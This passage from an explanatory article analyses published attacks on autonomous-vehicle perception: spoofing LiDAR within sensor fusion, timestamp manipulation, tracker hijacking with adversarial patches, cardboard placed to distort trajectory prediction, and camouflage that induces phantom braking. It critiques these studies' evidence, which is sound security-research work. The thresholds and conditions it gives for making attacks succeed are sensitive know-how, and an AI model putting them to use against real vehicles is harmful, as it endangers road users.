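fused distance = (w₁ × d₁ + w₂ × d₂) ÷ (w₁ + w₂), where w = 1 ÷ (standard error)²

Suppose a car is 20 metres ahead. The camera correctly reports 20 metres, with a standard error of 2 metres. The LiDAR has a standard error of 0.1 metres, but it is under attack and reports 10 metres. The weights are 100 for the LiDAR and 0.25 for the camera, so the fused distance is (100 × 10 + 0.25 × 20) ÷ 100.25, or about 10.02 metres. The camera's correct reading moves the result only about 2.5 centimetres from the LiDAR's false one.

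The formula also gives the fused distance a standard error of just under 0.1 metres, because the standard error depends only on the two variances and not on whether the readings agree. The planner therefore receives a badly wrong distance labelled as very precise. Inverse-variance weighting suits ordinary noise, where it is right to trust a LiDAR more than a camera. But the LiDAR's standard error measures only its noise and doesn't account for the chance that somebody is sending it false pulses.

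A separate check for disagreement would catch this case. It divides the gap between the readings by the standard error of that gap:

10 ÷ √(0.1² + 2²) ≈ 5

If the errors follow a normal distribution, a gap of five standard errors arises by chance less than once in a million comparisons, so the software can safely treat such a gap as a fault or an attack.

Smaller errors in a falsified distance are harder to detect. If the check raises an alarm at three standard errors, a false distance within 6 metres of the camera's reading passes. Lowering the threshold would narrow that margin but increase false alarms. Even at three standard errors, a car that makes ten independent comparisons a second would get a false alarm about every 37 seconds for each object it tracks.

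An alarm also doesn't identify which sensor is wrong. The cautious response is to trust the nearer reading and brake, but this lets an attacker cause phantom braking. The same problem arises when two sensors disagree about whether an object exists. If the software accepts an object detected by only one sensor, an attacker must deceive both to hide a real car, but a phantom in either makes the automated vehicle brake. If the software requires both sensors to agree, a phantom in one has no effect, but an attacker can hide a real car by deceiving just one. A third sensor allows a majority vote, which defeats any attack on a single sensor as long as all three can see the object and the software can tell that their readings refer to the same one.

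Attackers can also wait until a car's software gives more weight to the sensor they can spoof. The software usually estimates the car's position by combining satellite navigation with LiDAR and motion sensors, and it gives satellite signals more weight when the other sensors become uncertain. Zhang and colleagues report that Shen, Won and colleagues spoofed the satellite signal in *Drift with Devil* (2020) at moments when it could override the more reliable sensors, and the car drifted off the road. The attack concerns the car's own position rather than other road users, but it shows that the protection an added sensor gives depends on its weight at the time.

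### One object that deceives several sensors

The calculation about missed pedestrians assumed that the two detectors fail for unrelated reasons. More generally,

P(both miss) = P(camera misses) × P(LiDAR misses, given that the camera misses)

The second factor can be close to 1 for a designed object, because a solid object's shape determines both where laser pulses land on it and how it looks in a photograph. A designer who controls the shape can therefore influence both sensors at once.

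Cao, Wang and colleagues (2021) used this idea in *Invisible for both Camera and LiDAR* to design a 3D-printable object that disrupts camera and LiDAR detection together, so that the software misses something lying in the road. *SoK: The Next Frontier in AV Security* (Khan, Islam and Hasan, 2026), a survey of 48 papers on attacks against perception, lists the attack's test settings as KITTI (a public dataset of drives around Karlsruhe), the LGSVL driving simulator and Baidu's Apollo. Zhang and colleagues rate the resulting error as continuous and close enough to the car to end in a collision.

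Adding radar makes an attack harder to design, because radio waves respond more to conductive surfaces and their angles than to fine shape or colour. But an object's surface can be misleading too. *Malicious Attacks against Multi-Sensor Fusion in Autonomous Driving* (Zhu, Miao and colleagues, 2024) used reflective objects to interfere with camera, LiDAR and radar at the same time. According to Khan and colleagues, the objects could get past the redundancy checks meant to catch a single bad sensor. The tests included physical trials as well as recorded data and Apollo.

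An attacker does not have to aim an object prepared in advance, but cannot adjust it as a car approaches, so it has to work against every sensor from many viewpoints. Hiding an obstacle is also hardest in the last few metres, where the car most needs to detect it. Zhang and colleagues describe an earlier attack on LiDAR alone that hid objects as near as 5 metres with some sensors, but became less effective as the object came closer, because LiDAR gets more points and finer detail from a nearby object.

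### False points behind a real picture

The frustum attack works without tampering with the camera. It exploits the fact that a camera image gives an object's direction far more reliably than its distance. When a camera detector draws a box around a car, the box corresponds to a volume that widens with distance from the lens. This volume is a frustum, a pyramid with its tip cut off, and anything inside it appears inside the same box in the image.

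Software that merges finished detections has to decide whether a LiDAR box and a camera box belong to the same object. A common rule, which Khan and colleagues set out, projects the LiDAR's 3D box into the image and accepts the match if the two boxes overlap enough:

overlap(projected LiDAR box, camera box) > threshold

Overlap means the area the boxes share divided by the total area they cover. Suppose a real car is 30 metres ahead, and false LiDAR points form a car of the same size at 25 metres in the same direction. The false car's box is 30 ÷ 25 times as wide and as tall as the real car's, so if the boxes share a centre, their overlap is (25 ÷ 30)², or 69 per cent, which a tolerant rule may accept. If the false car were at 15 metres, the overlap would be only 25 per cent. The camera detection supports the false car because it comes from a real car in the same direction but farther away.

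The disagreement check from the earlier example helps less at this range. If the camera's distance estimate comes from a stereo pair, its error grows with the square of the distance, so an error of 2 metres at 20 metres becomes 4.5 metres at 30 metres. At 30 metres, a false reading 5 metres too near is only about one standard error from the truth.

Hallyburton, Liu and colleagues introduced the attack in *Security Analysis of Camera-LiDAR Fusion Against Black-Box Attacks on Autonomous Vehicles* (2022). They altered only the LiDAR data, and Zhang and colleagues explain that carefully choosing the attacked region made these data dominate the fused result. The attack is hard to detect because the data from both sensors still match on the object's type and direction.

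The attacker needs a real object and can shift its apparent position only along the camera's line of sight, so the attack doesn't work on an empty road. The attacker must also place false points accurately, so in practice the attack mainly threatens cars whose LiDARs don't randomise their timing.

### Old data with a new timestamp

Sensor fusion only makes sense if the data describe the same moment. If they don't, the result can be wrong even when every measurement is genuine. A car travelling at 10 metres per second moves a metre in a tenth of a second, so if its camera image is current and its LiDAR scan is a tenth of a second old, a parked car will appear in two places a metre apart.

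*Temporal Misalignment Attacks against Multimodal Perception in Autonomous Driving*, by Shahriar, Al Barat and colleagues, describes an attack on this requirement called DejaVu. The attacker needs access to the vehicle's internal network, gained for example through physical contact, a remote software flaw or a compromised supplier. They can then disturb the clock that the sensors share, change message timestamps, or resend old messages as new. Each method makes the capture time that the software presumes differ from the actual one, so the software pairs an old scan with a fresh image.

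The team delayed the inputs of two published detectors, testing MVXNet on KITTI and BEVFusion on nuScenes. The scores below are average precision, a measure of detection accuracy where 100 is perfect.

| Detector and object | No delay | Camera one frame late | LiDAR one frame late | Both one frame late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MVXNet, cars | 84.1 | 84.1 | 9.7 | 9.7 |
| MVXNet, pedestrians | 87.6 | 87.6 | 34.2 | 34.2 |
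| BEVFusion, cars | 88.8 | 82.2 | 30.5 | 9.6 |
| BEVFusion, pedestrians | 88.1 | 85.0 | 57.2 | 25.6 |

MVXNet's scores barely change even when the camera is five frames late. The network tolerates the delay because it makes almost no use of the timing of the camera image, so a current image cannot correct a stale LiDAR scan. It appears to have learned much the same lopsided weighting that was written into the formula in the earlier example.

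The drop from 84.1 to 9.7 can include cars that the detector found but misplaced, so it does not measure the share of cars missed. Average precision counts a detection as correct only if its box overlaps the true one sufficiently, and KITTI's usual requirement for cars is 70 per cent. If the detector places a 4-metre car 1 metre too far forward, the boxes overlap by only 60 per cent and the detection counts as a failure. The paper's illustrations show shifted boxes as well as missed and false ones. A planner might tolerate a one-metre shift at 40 metres, but at 4 metres it could cause a collision. In BEVFusion's results, a LiDAR delay of five frames did no more damage than a delay of one, which is puzzling because the objects should have moved farther.

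Tracking, by contrast, was more vulnerable to camera delays than to LiDAR delays. Shahriar and colleagues tested a third model, which detects and tracks together, on KITTI. A camera delay of three frames reduced its tracking accuracy for cars from 82.1 to 22.1 and increased the number of times the model confused one car with another from 10 to 78. A LiDAR delay of the same length left accuracy at 81.3. Delaying both sensors equally did little harm to the tracker because the two streams still matched, but random delays of up to five frames in both reduced accuracy to 32.4.

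No single sensor therefore dominates in every fusion model. *Fusion Is Not Enough*, by Cheng, Choi and colleagues (2024), attacks fusion models through the camera alone. Khan and colleagues classify this as a hiding attack. An attacker who knows which sensor a model relies on can target that sensor.

Shahriar and colleagues also tested the attack beyond recorded benchmarks. On a small automotive network, they used three Raspberry Pi computers as the camera, LiDAR and fusion unit, and found that forged timestamps could produce mismatched pairs. The computers sent only one frame a second, so the test demonstrated the method but not its performance at driving speed. In a separate simulation with Autoware, the team reports collisions and phantom braking. The attack therefore succeeded at the system level, but it requires an attacker who is already inside the vehicle's network and may have more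 direct ways to do harm.

Attackers can also cause delays. Some adversarial patterns and spoofed points make a detector process so many candidate objects that its output arrives late, in some cases by more than 8 seconds, according to Zhang and colleagues. To test how such a delay affects fusion, they held back the LiDAR data by one second in the BEVFusion model on the nuScenes dataset. The fused output misplaced objects and missed a vehicle 10 metres ahead. They present this as a proof of concept from one scene, and they imposed the delay directly rather than through an attack.

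Besides sharing a clock, sensors can depend on each other's data. Software often uses satellite navigation to correct the distortion that the car's own movement causes in a LiDAR scan, so a false satellite signal can corrupt the scan even when the LiDAR works perfectly. Zhang and colleagues doubt that the published version of this attack is practical, because the attacker needs the victim's LiDAR data to design the false signal. But a car with this dependency still has fewer independent sources of information than it has sensors.

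### Two false signals at once

The most direct way to attack sensor fusion is to deceive each sensor separately with false signals that match. Khan and colleagues propose projecting an infrared image that looks like a pedestrian to the camera and spoofing LiDAR points at the corresponding place. If the two signals arrive together, a system that merges the sensors' features should detect a person-like texture and a person-like shape in the same spot.

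They tested the idea digitally by cutting pictures of real pedestrians out of KITTI images, pasting them into other KITTI scenes at a suitable size and brightness, and adding a cluster of synthetic LiDAR points as dense as those from a real pedestrian. In the scene they present, the detector reported the phantom pedestrian with a confidence of 0.74 and a real car with 0.43. They attribute the car's lower score to its distance. The survey gives no success rate over a larger set of scenes.

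A pasted photograph is much more convincing than anything an infrared laser is likely to produce. The projection has to get through the camera's infrared filter without saturating the image sensor, and haze and sunlight blur it. The survey acknowledges all this and claims only that the fusion logic would fail if an attacker could create such data.

Even that narrower claim is open to doubt. Khan and colleagues call the detector, PointPillars, a fusion model, but their background section lists it among the algorithms that process LiDAR point clouds, and its standard form takes no camera image. If they used the standard form, the pasted pedestrian had no effect on the score, and the simulation showed only that a LiDAR detector accepts well-made LiDAR points. The underlying argument doesn't depend on the simulation, since a consistency check can't flag two inputs that are consistent. But the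 simulation is weak evidence that real fusion software would accept this particular pair.

### How many attacks have faced fusion?

Khan and colleagues conclude that as cars combine more sensors, "attackers exploit the very redundancy meant to ensure safety". This fits the frustum attack, which uses the rule for matching boxes, and DejaVu, which uses the need to align two streams, since a camera-only car has no LiDAR scan to mismatch. But redundancy hinders attacks that use paired false signals or objects that deceive several sensors, because the attacker must do more work to overcome it than a single sensor would have required.

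Few studies have tested whether combining sensors stops these attacks. Of the 59 attacks on object detection or localisation that Zhang and colleagues surveyed, researchers had tested only 4 against sensor fusion. Khan and colleagues, who selected and counted papers differently, found that only 7 of 48 papers attacked fusion, three through a single sensor and four by coordinating attacks on several. Sixteen of the 48 proposed fusion as a defence, often without testing whether it would stop the attack they had demonstrated.

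Without these tests, the danger to cars with several sensors could be overestimated or underestimated. Success rates from the 55 attacks never tested against fusion probably overstate it, because those experiments had no other sensor to contradict the attacked one. But the best-known attacks that were tested against fusion were designed to defeat it, so their success is weak evidence of how an ordinary spoofing attack would fare. The most useful experiment would be to run the existing single-sensor attacks unchanged against several fusion designs and count how many still alter the car's driving.

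Khan and colleagues give practical reasons why researchers seldom do this. Coordinated attacks need expensive equipment and knowledge of several fields, common simulators do not model the physics of spoofing, and manufacturers rarely let academics examine their fusion software. The experiments therefore use open models such as BEVFusion, which Shahriar and colleagues say is also used in industry-grade software, including Autoware. A commercial car may add checks for disagreement between sensors that these models lack, or it may rely on its LiDAR just as heavily. Until manufacturers disclose how their software resolves such disagreements, a list of a car's sensors is a poor guide to how well the car would withstand an attack on one of them.

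## How does a position error become a false prediction of movement?

A car is parked at the roadside, with its nearer side 1.5 metres from the path that an automated vehicle plans to take. The parked car does not move. But in three frames half a second apart, the detector places its bounding box 0.3, 0.6 and then 0.9 metres too close to that path. The tracker links the three boxes into one track, and the track shows movement:

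apparent speed = (0.9 − 0.3) ÷ 1 second = 0.6 metres per second

In the third frame the gap appears to be 0.6 metres. A constant-velocity forecast closes it one second later, so the planner has to allow for a car pulling out. The forecast also gets worse the further ahead it looks:

forecast error after T seconds = 0.9 + 0.6 × T

After three seconds it is wrong by 2.7 metres, although no box was ever wrong by more than 0.9.

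False movement comes from a change in the error between frames. If the box had been 0.9 metres too close in all three frames, the apparent speed would have been zero. The vehicle might have given the parked car more room, but it would have had no reason to expect the car to pull out. Under the rules Zhang and colleagues use to trace how errors spread, a detection error reaches tracking or prediction only if it changes over time, and to reach prediction it must also occur reliably in every frame.

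Ordinary detectors misplace boxes too, usually by a little and in varying directions. If the errors are independent, with standard deviation σ, and the software fits a straight line through n positions taken Δt seconds apart, the standard error of the fitted speed is

(σ ÷ Δt) × √(12 ÷ (n × (n² − 1)))

If each position has a random error of 10 centimetres and the sensor records ten frames a second, one second of history (11 positions) gives a speed accurate to about 0.10 metres per second. Two seconds of history improve that to 0.04. A longer history cancels most of the random error, but a box that drifts steadily at 0.6 metres per second throughout still appears to move at 0.6. If a Kalman filter has tracked a parked car for some time, its speed estimate will change little when the drift begins, then gradually approach the drift speed.

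This amplification could help attackers who spoof LiDAR, because they struggle to place a phantom within 5 metres of a modern vehicle. Zhang and colleagues point out that the phantom may not need to be so close. If an attacker makes it move at medium range, the predictor may forecast that it will cross the vehicle's path, and the planner may brake for the forecast. The attacker would still have to control the phantom's position over many frames, which in practice requires a LiDAR without timing randomisation.

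### Pulling a track away from its object

Because detectors make mistakes, a tracker confirms and deletes tracks only after a delay. *Fooling Detection Alone is Not Enough* (Jia, Lu and colleagues, 2019) gives recommended settings of 6 frames to confirm a track and 60 to delete one, for a camera that records 30 frames a second. An attacker trying to erase a car by hiding it from the detector would have to succeed for 60 frames in a row, or two seconds.

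The paper concludes that such an attacker needs a success rate of at least 98 per cent per frame. Even that is too low if frames are independent, because a rate of 98.3 per cent gives only a 36 per cent chance of 60 successes in a row. A 90 per cent chance would require a rate of about 99.8 per cent. The required rate would be lower if successes clustered, but no published attack had come close to it.

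Jia and colleagues at Baidu and the University of California, Irvine, found an easier method, which they call tracker hijacking. An adversarial patch on a car makes the detector replace the car's real box with a similar one slightly to the side. The tracker still matches the shifted box to the car's existing track, and the filter computes a false velocity from the jump. When the patch stops working, the detector again reports the car in the right place, but by then the track has moved so far along its false course that the real box no longer overlaps it enough to match.

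The shifted box has to satisfy two conditions. It must be far enough from the track to give it a large false velocity, but close enough for the tracker to accept the match. For two boxes of equal size, one of them shifted sideways,

overlap = (width − shift) ÷ (width + shift)

If a tracker matches any boxes that overlap by more than 30 per cent, the box around a car 1.8 metres wide can jump sideways by almost a metre and still match. At 30 frames a second, a one-metre jump between frames corresponds to a speed of 30 metres per second. The filter includes only part of that speed in its estimate, but that can be enough to separate the track from the car.

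The team tested the method on 20 suitable clips, picked by hand from 100 sampled at random from Berkeley Deep Drive, a public collection of dashcam videos. In ten clips, the attack was meant to make a parked car appear to move into the road. In the other ten, it was meant to make a car driving ahead appear to move out of the way. An attack counted as successful if, once it had stopped, the tracker could no longer match the real car's box to any existing track. On average, the patch had to work for only two or three consecutive frames. With three frames, the success rate was close to 100 per cent, compared with at most 25 per cent for an attack that only hid the car from the detector.

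One frame was sometimes enough to hijack the tracker, depending on how much weight the Kalman filter gave the detector. The single-frame success rate was 50 per cent at one common setting but fell to 30 per cent at a setting that gave the detector more weight, so giving new measurements more weight did not always make hijacking easier. Parked cars were easier targets than moving ones. From a passing vehicle, a parked car appears to slide backwards and away, so a false velocity towards the middle of the road is very different from the true one, which makes it harder for the tracker to match the real box afterwards.

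The two directions of attack would have quite different consequences. A parked car's track that drifts into the road can last for the full 60 frames, and a car that appears to cut in for two seconds could well cause an emergency stop. When the attack moves a leading car's track aside, the real car is missing for only 0.2 seconds at the recommended setting, until the tracker confirms a new track for it. Jia and colleagues suggest that this could end in a crash, but two cars travelling at similar speeds hardly get closer in that time, so a single hijack would be dangerous mainly if the leading car was already braking hard.

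Designers can shorten the life of a false track by having the tracker delete unmatched tracks sooner. In tests with a setting that deletes a track after 5 unmatched frames, about a sixth of a second, hijacking still worked, though the false track would disappear almost at once. But with this setting, an attacker who only wants to hide a car needs to succeed in just 5 frames instead of 60, and the tracker loses real pedestrians more often when something passes in front of them.

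All of these results are digital. The researchers altered recorded video, knew the internals of the detector and the tracker, and did not connect a planner. They showed that a track can be hijacked, but not how a vehicle would respond. Zhang and colleagues report that a team led by Müller later projected patterns into a physical scene and produced a similar effect on trackers that follow an object by its appearance. Zhou, Ye and colleagues (2023), in *F&F Attack*, caution that attacks on the matching step may have to be designed for a particular tracker and so work poorly on others. Most tracking attacks also assume that the vehicle detects objects by camera alone.

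### Losing a track by changing the label

An attacker can also break a track by changing the detected category of an object while leaving its box in the right place. Trackers use the category as well as the position because a motorcycle accelerates and turns differently from a lorry, and because two overlapping boxes with different labels probably belong to different objects. According to Zhang and colleagues, Apollo and Autoware both adjust their tracking settings to the type of object and penalise a match between a box and a track of another type.

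They tried to exploit this in a scene from nuScenes, using a fusion detector (BEVFusion), a published tracker (AB3DMOT) and a learned predictor (Trajectron++). They changed the label of a nearby car to "motorcycle". The tracker started a new track for the motorcycle and, after half a second without a match for the car, deleted the car's track along with its motion history. The new track was still too short for the predictor to use, so for a time the automated vehicle had no forecast for a real car close to it.

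The attack is easier than hijacking because any wrong label will do and the box can stay where it is. If a planner treats an object without a forecast as stationary, the attack does no harm when the object is a parked car, but the planner could badly misjudge a car that is about to cross its path. Labels can also change without an attack, as they did when the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018 repeatedly reclassified her.

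Zhang and colleagues present the experiment as a proof of concept. They inserted the false label directly into the software and cite earlier work as evidence that a physical attack could sustain such a label. AB3DMOT also keeps categories completely separate, whereas a tracker that only penalises a category mismatch might keep the old track if the boxes overlap closely enough. A designer could remove much of the weakness by letting a track carry several possible labels, though this would cause some wrong matches in dense traffic.

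### When the vehicle is wrong about its own position

Sensors measure where other road users are relative to the vehicle. To place them on a map, the software adds the vehicle's own estimated position:

object's position on the map = vehicle's position + object's position relative to the vehicle

Any error in the first term, the vehicle's estimate of its own position, passes straight into the result. If that estimate drifts sideways by 0.3 metres every half second, every parked car in view appears to drift at 0.6 metres per second, even though each detection is perfect. A complete version of the calculation also rotates the relative position by the vehicle's heading, so an error in heading displaces objects too.

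Zhang and colleagues tested this with the same three models by adding errors of less than a metre to the vehicle's estimated position before detection and tracking. These errors displaced every observed trajectory. In the case they present, the predictor then forecast that another car would accelerate towards the vehicle. This method could appeal to an attacker because it doesn't require putting anything in the road. False satellite signals or interference with the motion sensors could in principle cause such an error from a distance.

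The experiment shows that a learned predictor can be sensitive to errors of this size, but not how often this happens. It covers one representative case under "a certain perturbation", and the researchers introduced the error in software. A real attacker would have to overcome the vehicle's other sources of position data, such as matching LiDAR scans against a map, and control the error with some precision. The effect should be easier to notice than a single displaced box, since parked cars, lamp posts and walls would all shift together. Software that compared the apparent movement of several fixed objects could trace it to an error in the vehicle's own position.

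### Cardboard beside a parked car

The first attack to reach trajectory prediction through physical objects targeted LiDAR. Earlier attacks on prediction required someone to drive a real car along a calculated path. In *A First Physical-World Trajectory Prediction Attack via LiDAR-induced Deceptions in Autonomous Driving*, Lou, Zhu and colleagues (2024) instead placed ordinary objects, in practice pieces of cardboard, near a parked car. The LiDAR recorded the cardboard as a few extra points, which altered the car's apparent shape and caused the detector to misjudge its position and heading.

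Most random arrangements do no harm. An object may make the predictor forecast that the parked car will move, but in a direction that doesn't affect the approaching vehicle. The team simulated 500 candidate positions for the objects in each of 100 nuScenes scenes to learn what was achievable. The resulting box was usually within a metre of the correct position along each axis. The heading errors formed distinct clusters, including one in which the car appeared to face the opposite way.

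The team then tested which part of a track influences a forecast most, using two learned predictors, Trajectron++ and AgentFormer, that each take an object's five most recent states as input. Without an attack, the forecast path of the parked car and the planned path of the vehicle were 6.3 metres apart on average. Corrupting only the oldest state in AgentFormer's input reduced this to 5.9 metres, while corrupting only the newest reduced it to 3.9 metres. For Trajectron++, corrupting the newest state reduced it to 2.7 metres. The newest state has such a large effect partly because Trajectron++ processes the states in order and depends heavily on the last, and because AgentFormer measures everything relative to the current position, so an error there distorts the whole history.

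A learned predictor can therefore forecast false movement from a single incorrect state, without needing the steady drift in the constant-velocity example. The predictor also receives each vehicle's heading, and a parked car that suddenly appears to point into the road looks like a car about to pull out.

This finding simplified the attack. Object placements that the team had found by trial and error for one approach speed stopped working at another, because the vehicle saw the car from a different sequence of positions. The team then focused on a single point on the road, because the vehicle sees the same thing there at any speed and the newest state has the most influence on the prediction. They also averaged over a range of speeds when choosing where to place the objects.

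In the 100 nuScenes scenes, the attack achieved a "collision rate" of up to 63 per cent. This is the proportion of cases in which the false forecast for the parked car crossed the vehicle's planned path, and no actual collisions occurred. The rate therefore measures how often the attack gave the planner something to react to, and a sensible planner would react by avoiding the parked car's predicted path.

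Of the 400 trajectories the planner produced, from 100 scenes at four speeds each, more than half changed enough for Lou and colleagues to class them as sudden braking, sudden acceleration or a lane change. These results came from a version of the attack limited to 100 trial queries of the vehicle's software, while the 63 per cent figure required 2,000. A change of 2 metres along the road or 1 metre across it was enough to count, so the categories include milder manoeuvres than their names suggest.

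The attacker in these tests had white-box knowledge of the detector, the tracker and the predictor. When the team planned the attack on Trajectron++ and ran it against AgentFormer, the highest collision rate was 31 per cent. This is a better guide to how an attack would perform on unfamiliar software, although the test still favoured the attacker, who had full knowledge of the detector and tracker. Attacks may transfer better between predictors when they corrupt the whole track. *From Stealthy Data Fabrication to Unsafe Driving* (2026), which concerns false data sent by other vehicles, reports comparable danger across predictors and attributes it to tracking errors.

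For the physical trials, the team parked a Tesla Model 3 and drove a test car with a roof-mounted LiDAR past it. They counted a trial as a success if the planned path differed on average by more than 1 metre from the path planned without the attack. Each row of the table covers five trials.

| Condition | Successes out of 5 |
|---|---|
| Parked car on the left, 5 km/h | 5 |
| Parked car on the left, 10 km/h | 4 |
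| Parked car on the right, 5 km/h | 4 |
| Parked car on the right, 10 km/h | 5 |
| Random placement, left | 0 |
| Random placement, right | 0 |
| Left, 5 km/h, objects moved 0.1 metres | 3 |
| Left, 5 km/h, objects moved 0.3 metres | 1 |
| Left, 5 km/h, test car 1 metre further left | 2 |
| Left, 5 km/h, test car 1 metre further right | 3 |

In the main test, the attack succeeded in 18 of 20 attempts, and the random placements show that cardboard alone does not explain this result. The lower rows show that the attack depended on narrow conditions. It almost always failed when the placement was off by 30 centimetres, and it failed about half the time when the vehicle kept a metre further to one side of the lane.

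The test car collected LiDAR and position data as it drove past, and the researchers fed the recordings to the driving software afterwards. The trials therefore show that real cardboard, scanned by a real LiDAR, can change the software's plan. They did not test a closed loop, because the car did not brake or swerve in response. The low speed also limits what can be learned from them. At 10 km/h, a car braking at 3 metres per second squared stops in about 1.3 metres, so there is little danger from a following driver.

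Lou and colleagues acknowledge that the effect fades once the vehicle passes the chosen point. The corrupted state becomes part of the history, where it carries less weight, and a vehicle that began to brake may resume normal driving. If a planner recalculates ten times a second and brakes at 5 metres per second squared for a single cycle, the vehicle slows by only half a metre per second, which passengers would feel as a jolt. To force a stop, the false forecast has to persist for many cycles, which is consistent with Zhang and colleagues' rule about continuity. The abrupt changes of heading are another weakness, since a real car cannot turn round between two frames, and the team based a defence on this.

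### Camouflage that works because the view changes

*Still Camouflage, Moving Illusion* (Ju, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a fixed pattern for a car's bodywork whose effect on a camera detector grows as the viewing angle changes. Adversarial patches are normally designed to work despite such changes, but this pattern relies on them. As another vehicle passes, its camera records the pattern from one angle after another, and the detector places its box around the patterned car a little further towards the road each time. The pattern needs no power or aiming.

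They chose the pattern to produce the kind of drift described in the opening example. In simplified form, over three frames, it should maximise

d₁ + d₂ + d₃ − λ × [(d₂ − d₁ − s)² + (d₃ − d₂ − s)²]

where d is the displacement of the box in each frame, s is the desired step between frames and λ sets how much evenness matters. The first part rewards large displacements and the second penalises uneven steps. In the scenario that the paper illustrates, the displacements were 0.31, 0.63 and 0.91 metres. The predictor then forecast that the car would come within 0.18 metres of the vehicle's planned path, and the planner braked.

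When the team removed the penalty for uneven steps, the displacement in the last frame fell from 0.68 to 0.51 metres. The share of scenarios in which the planner braked hard fell much more, from 57.5 to 26.7 per cent with one combination of tracker, predictor and planner, and from 65.0 to 41.7 per cent with another. Uneven displacements were therefore much less effective at causing hard braking, even though they were only moderately smaller.

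The tests covered 220 scenarios from nuScenes. The headline success rate of 87.5 per cent represents seven out of eight scenarios with a van as the target, and the researchers optimised the camouflage on the same eight scenarios. Across the ten groups in which they optimised and tested the camouflage on the same scenarios, 100 scenarios in total, average success was 75.6 per cent.

The other 120 scenarios give a better idea of how the camouflage would perform in situations its designer had not seen. The team optimised it on four-fifths of the scenarios in a group and tested it on the rest, rotating the split until they had tested it on every scenario. Success ranged from 48 to 67 per cent, depending on the type of car, the detector and the rest of the driving software. The displacements averaged 0.12, 0.29 and 0.52 metres and increased from frame to frame in about 71 per cent of cases.

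A scenario counted as a success if the planner called for braking of at least 3 metres per second squared within the three frames. Ju and colleagues call this hard braking, though it is less than half the deceleration of an emergency stop on a dry road. When they removed the instruction to push the box towards the road, the last displacement averaged only 0.12 metres, yet 16 to 23 per cent of scenarios still counted as successes. The drift itself therefore probably contributes less than the full success rates imply.

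The team assumed white-box access to the detector but no knowledge of the tracker, predictor or planner. This slightly understates the knowledge they used, because they ran a downstream pipeline to work out which direction and step size would disturb the planner most. Knowledge of the detector mattered more. A camouflage designed for one of the three detectors displaced the box by 0.43 to 0.68 metres in the last frame on that detector, but by at most 0.13 metres on another, sometimes in the wrong direction. This version of the attack would probably fail against a company that keeps its detector secret. The design transferred better from one type of car to another, with displacements of about 0.35 metres.

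The researchers did not test the camouflage physically. They rendered it onto cars in recorded images, allowing for printable colours and small position errors, again without a closed loop. They also chose scenes in which the viewing angle changed enough for the method to work. The displacement was larger when the target was close, the light was good and the relative speed was low. The detectors used only cameras, whereas a vehicle with LiDAR would measure the bodywork's position directly.

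### Would driving software predict a parked car at all?

Both attacks used a chain of published research models that forecast the movement of every tracked object. Zhang and colleagues object that complete driving software does not forecast every object. Apollo smooths an object's past trajectory before predicting its movement, and may skip the prediction if the object is moving too slowly. Their objection is to the attack by Lou and colleagues, which needs a forecast for a parked car. They conclude that in Apollo "such a static object would not be predicted".

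If the software makes no forecast for anything slower than, say, 1 metre per second, small position errors would not lead to a false prediction of movement. The parked car in the opening example, with an apparent speed of 0.6 metres per second, would still be treated as an obstacle at the roadside. So would a parked car under the average camouflage in Ju and colleagues' tests, which would appear to move at about 0.4 metres per second if the three frames were half a second apart, as annotated nuScenes frames are.

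But the software uses speed to determine whether the car is moving, and it takes that speed from the track the attack has corrupted. A box that jumps by a metre in half a second implies a speed of 2 metres per second, which would pass the threshold unless smoothing reduced it first. Whether Lou and colleagues' attack would work in Apollo therefore depends on the size of the jumps, the strength of the smoothing and the exact threshold. Zhang and colleagues base their argument on the software's design and report no test of it. Running the recordings from the cardboard trials through Apollo would test it directly.

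A speed threshold has a small drawback, because the software has no forecast for a car entering the road until the car reaches that speed. If the threshold is 1 metre per second, a driver who pulls out with an acceleration of 1 metre per second squared takes one second to reach it and has moved half a metre by then.

The objection also applies only to stationary objects. Ju and colleagues sorted their scenarios by the target's direction of travel, and Apollo would also produce a forecast for a moving car with the same camouflage. Apollo's choice of prediction method may help with moving cars. Zhang and colleagues explain that earlier studies attacked a learned predictor, which Apollo uses only when an object is close and the road has no clear lane markings. In other cases, the forecast depends mainly on lane information, so Apollo may still expect a car that seems to drift half a metre sideways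 to follow its lane. This makes Apollo less likely to predict a false cut-in, but possibly slower to recognise a real one.

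## Can people manipulate a vehicle that sees them correctly?

A real movement can mislead a predictor, just as a false one can. Suppose a car is driving in the middle of the lane next to an automated vehicle. The lane is 3.7 metres wide and the car is 1.7 metres wide, which leaves a metre on each side. In half a second, the driver moves 0.2 metres towards the automated vehicle. The sensors measure this correctly, and the track shows a true sideways speed of 0.4 metres per second. A constant-velocity forecast then predicts that the car will cross the lane line two seconds later, but the driver can make that forecast wrong simply by straightening up.

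Every sensor is correct, so comparing their readings can't expose this deception, though it might expose a misplaced bounding box. Ordinary drivers also drift within their lanes, so a vehicle that braked for every small drift would be unusable. The predictor has to separate the drifts that matter from those that don't, and an attacker can search for the ones it gets wrong.

### Small movements and large forecast errors

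*On Adversarial Robustness of Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Vehicles* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2022) describes an early search of this kind. The researchers altered one car's path in recorded traffic by at most 1 metre at any point, so that a car in the middle of its lane would stay in it. The car's speed, acceleration and rate of change of acceleration also had to stay within three standard deviations of the average in the recordings. Within those limits, the software searched for the path that produced the largest forecast error.

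The team tested three predictors on 100 scenes from each of three datasets: nuScenes, Baidu's Apolloscape recordings of city traffic, and NGSIM's recordings of American highway traffic. The attacks raised the average displacement error by 167 per cent. In 62.2 per cent of attacks, the forecast moved by more than 1.85 metres on average, which is half a lane's width and enough to put the car's last predicted position in the wrong lane. Even when the team allowed the car to deviate by only 0.2 metres, the error on Apolloscape rose by 86 per cent.

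The attack worked about as well without knowledge of the predictor's internals (black-box) as with it (white-box). An attacker has only a few positions on a flat road to adjust, each within tight limits, so trial and error can cover the possibilities.

In one scene, the attack made a car alongside the automated vehicle appear to be changing lanes. The car's path deviated by no more than half a metre over three seconds, but the average leftward error in the forecast rose from 0.18 to 1.27 metres. Apollo's planning rules would then have required braking at 12 metres per second squared, more than an ordinary car can achieve on a dry road. In another scene, the attack concealed a real lane change, giving the automated vehicle 2.5 seconds less warning. Concealment is more dangerous, since false braking causes a crash only if somebody behind fails to stop.

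Zhang and colleagues also staged a false lane change against Apollo 6.0 in a simulator, and the vehicle braked. The attack therefore worked against the full driving system, but they demonstrated it only once, and Apollo relies on its learned predictor only in some situations.

### One false forecast or six

The headline figures describe a single forecast. One false forecast may cause no more than a jolt, so the 2022 team also looked for paths that would mislead six consecutive Apolloscape forecasts, which cover three seconds.

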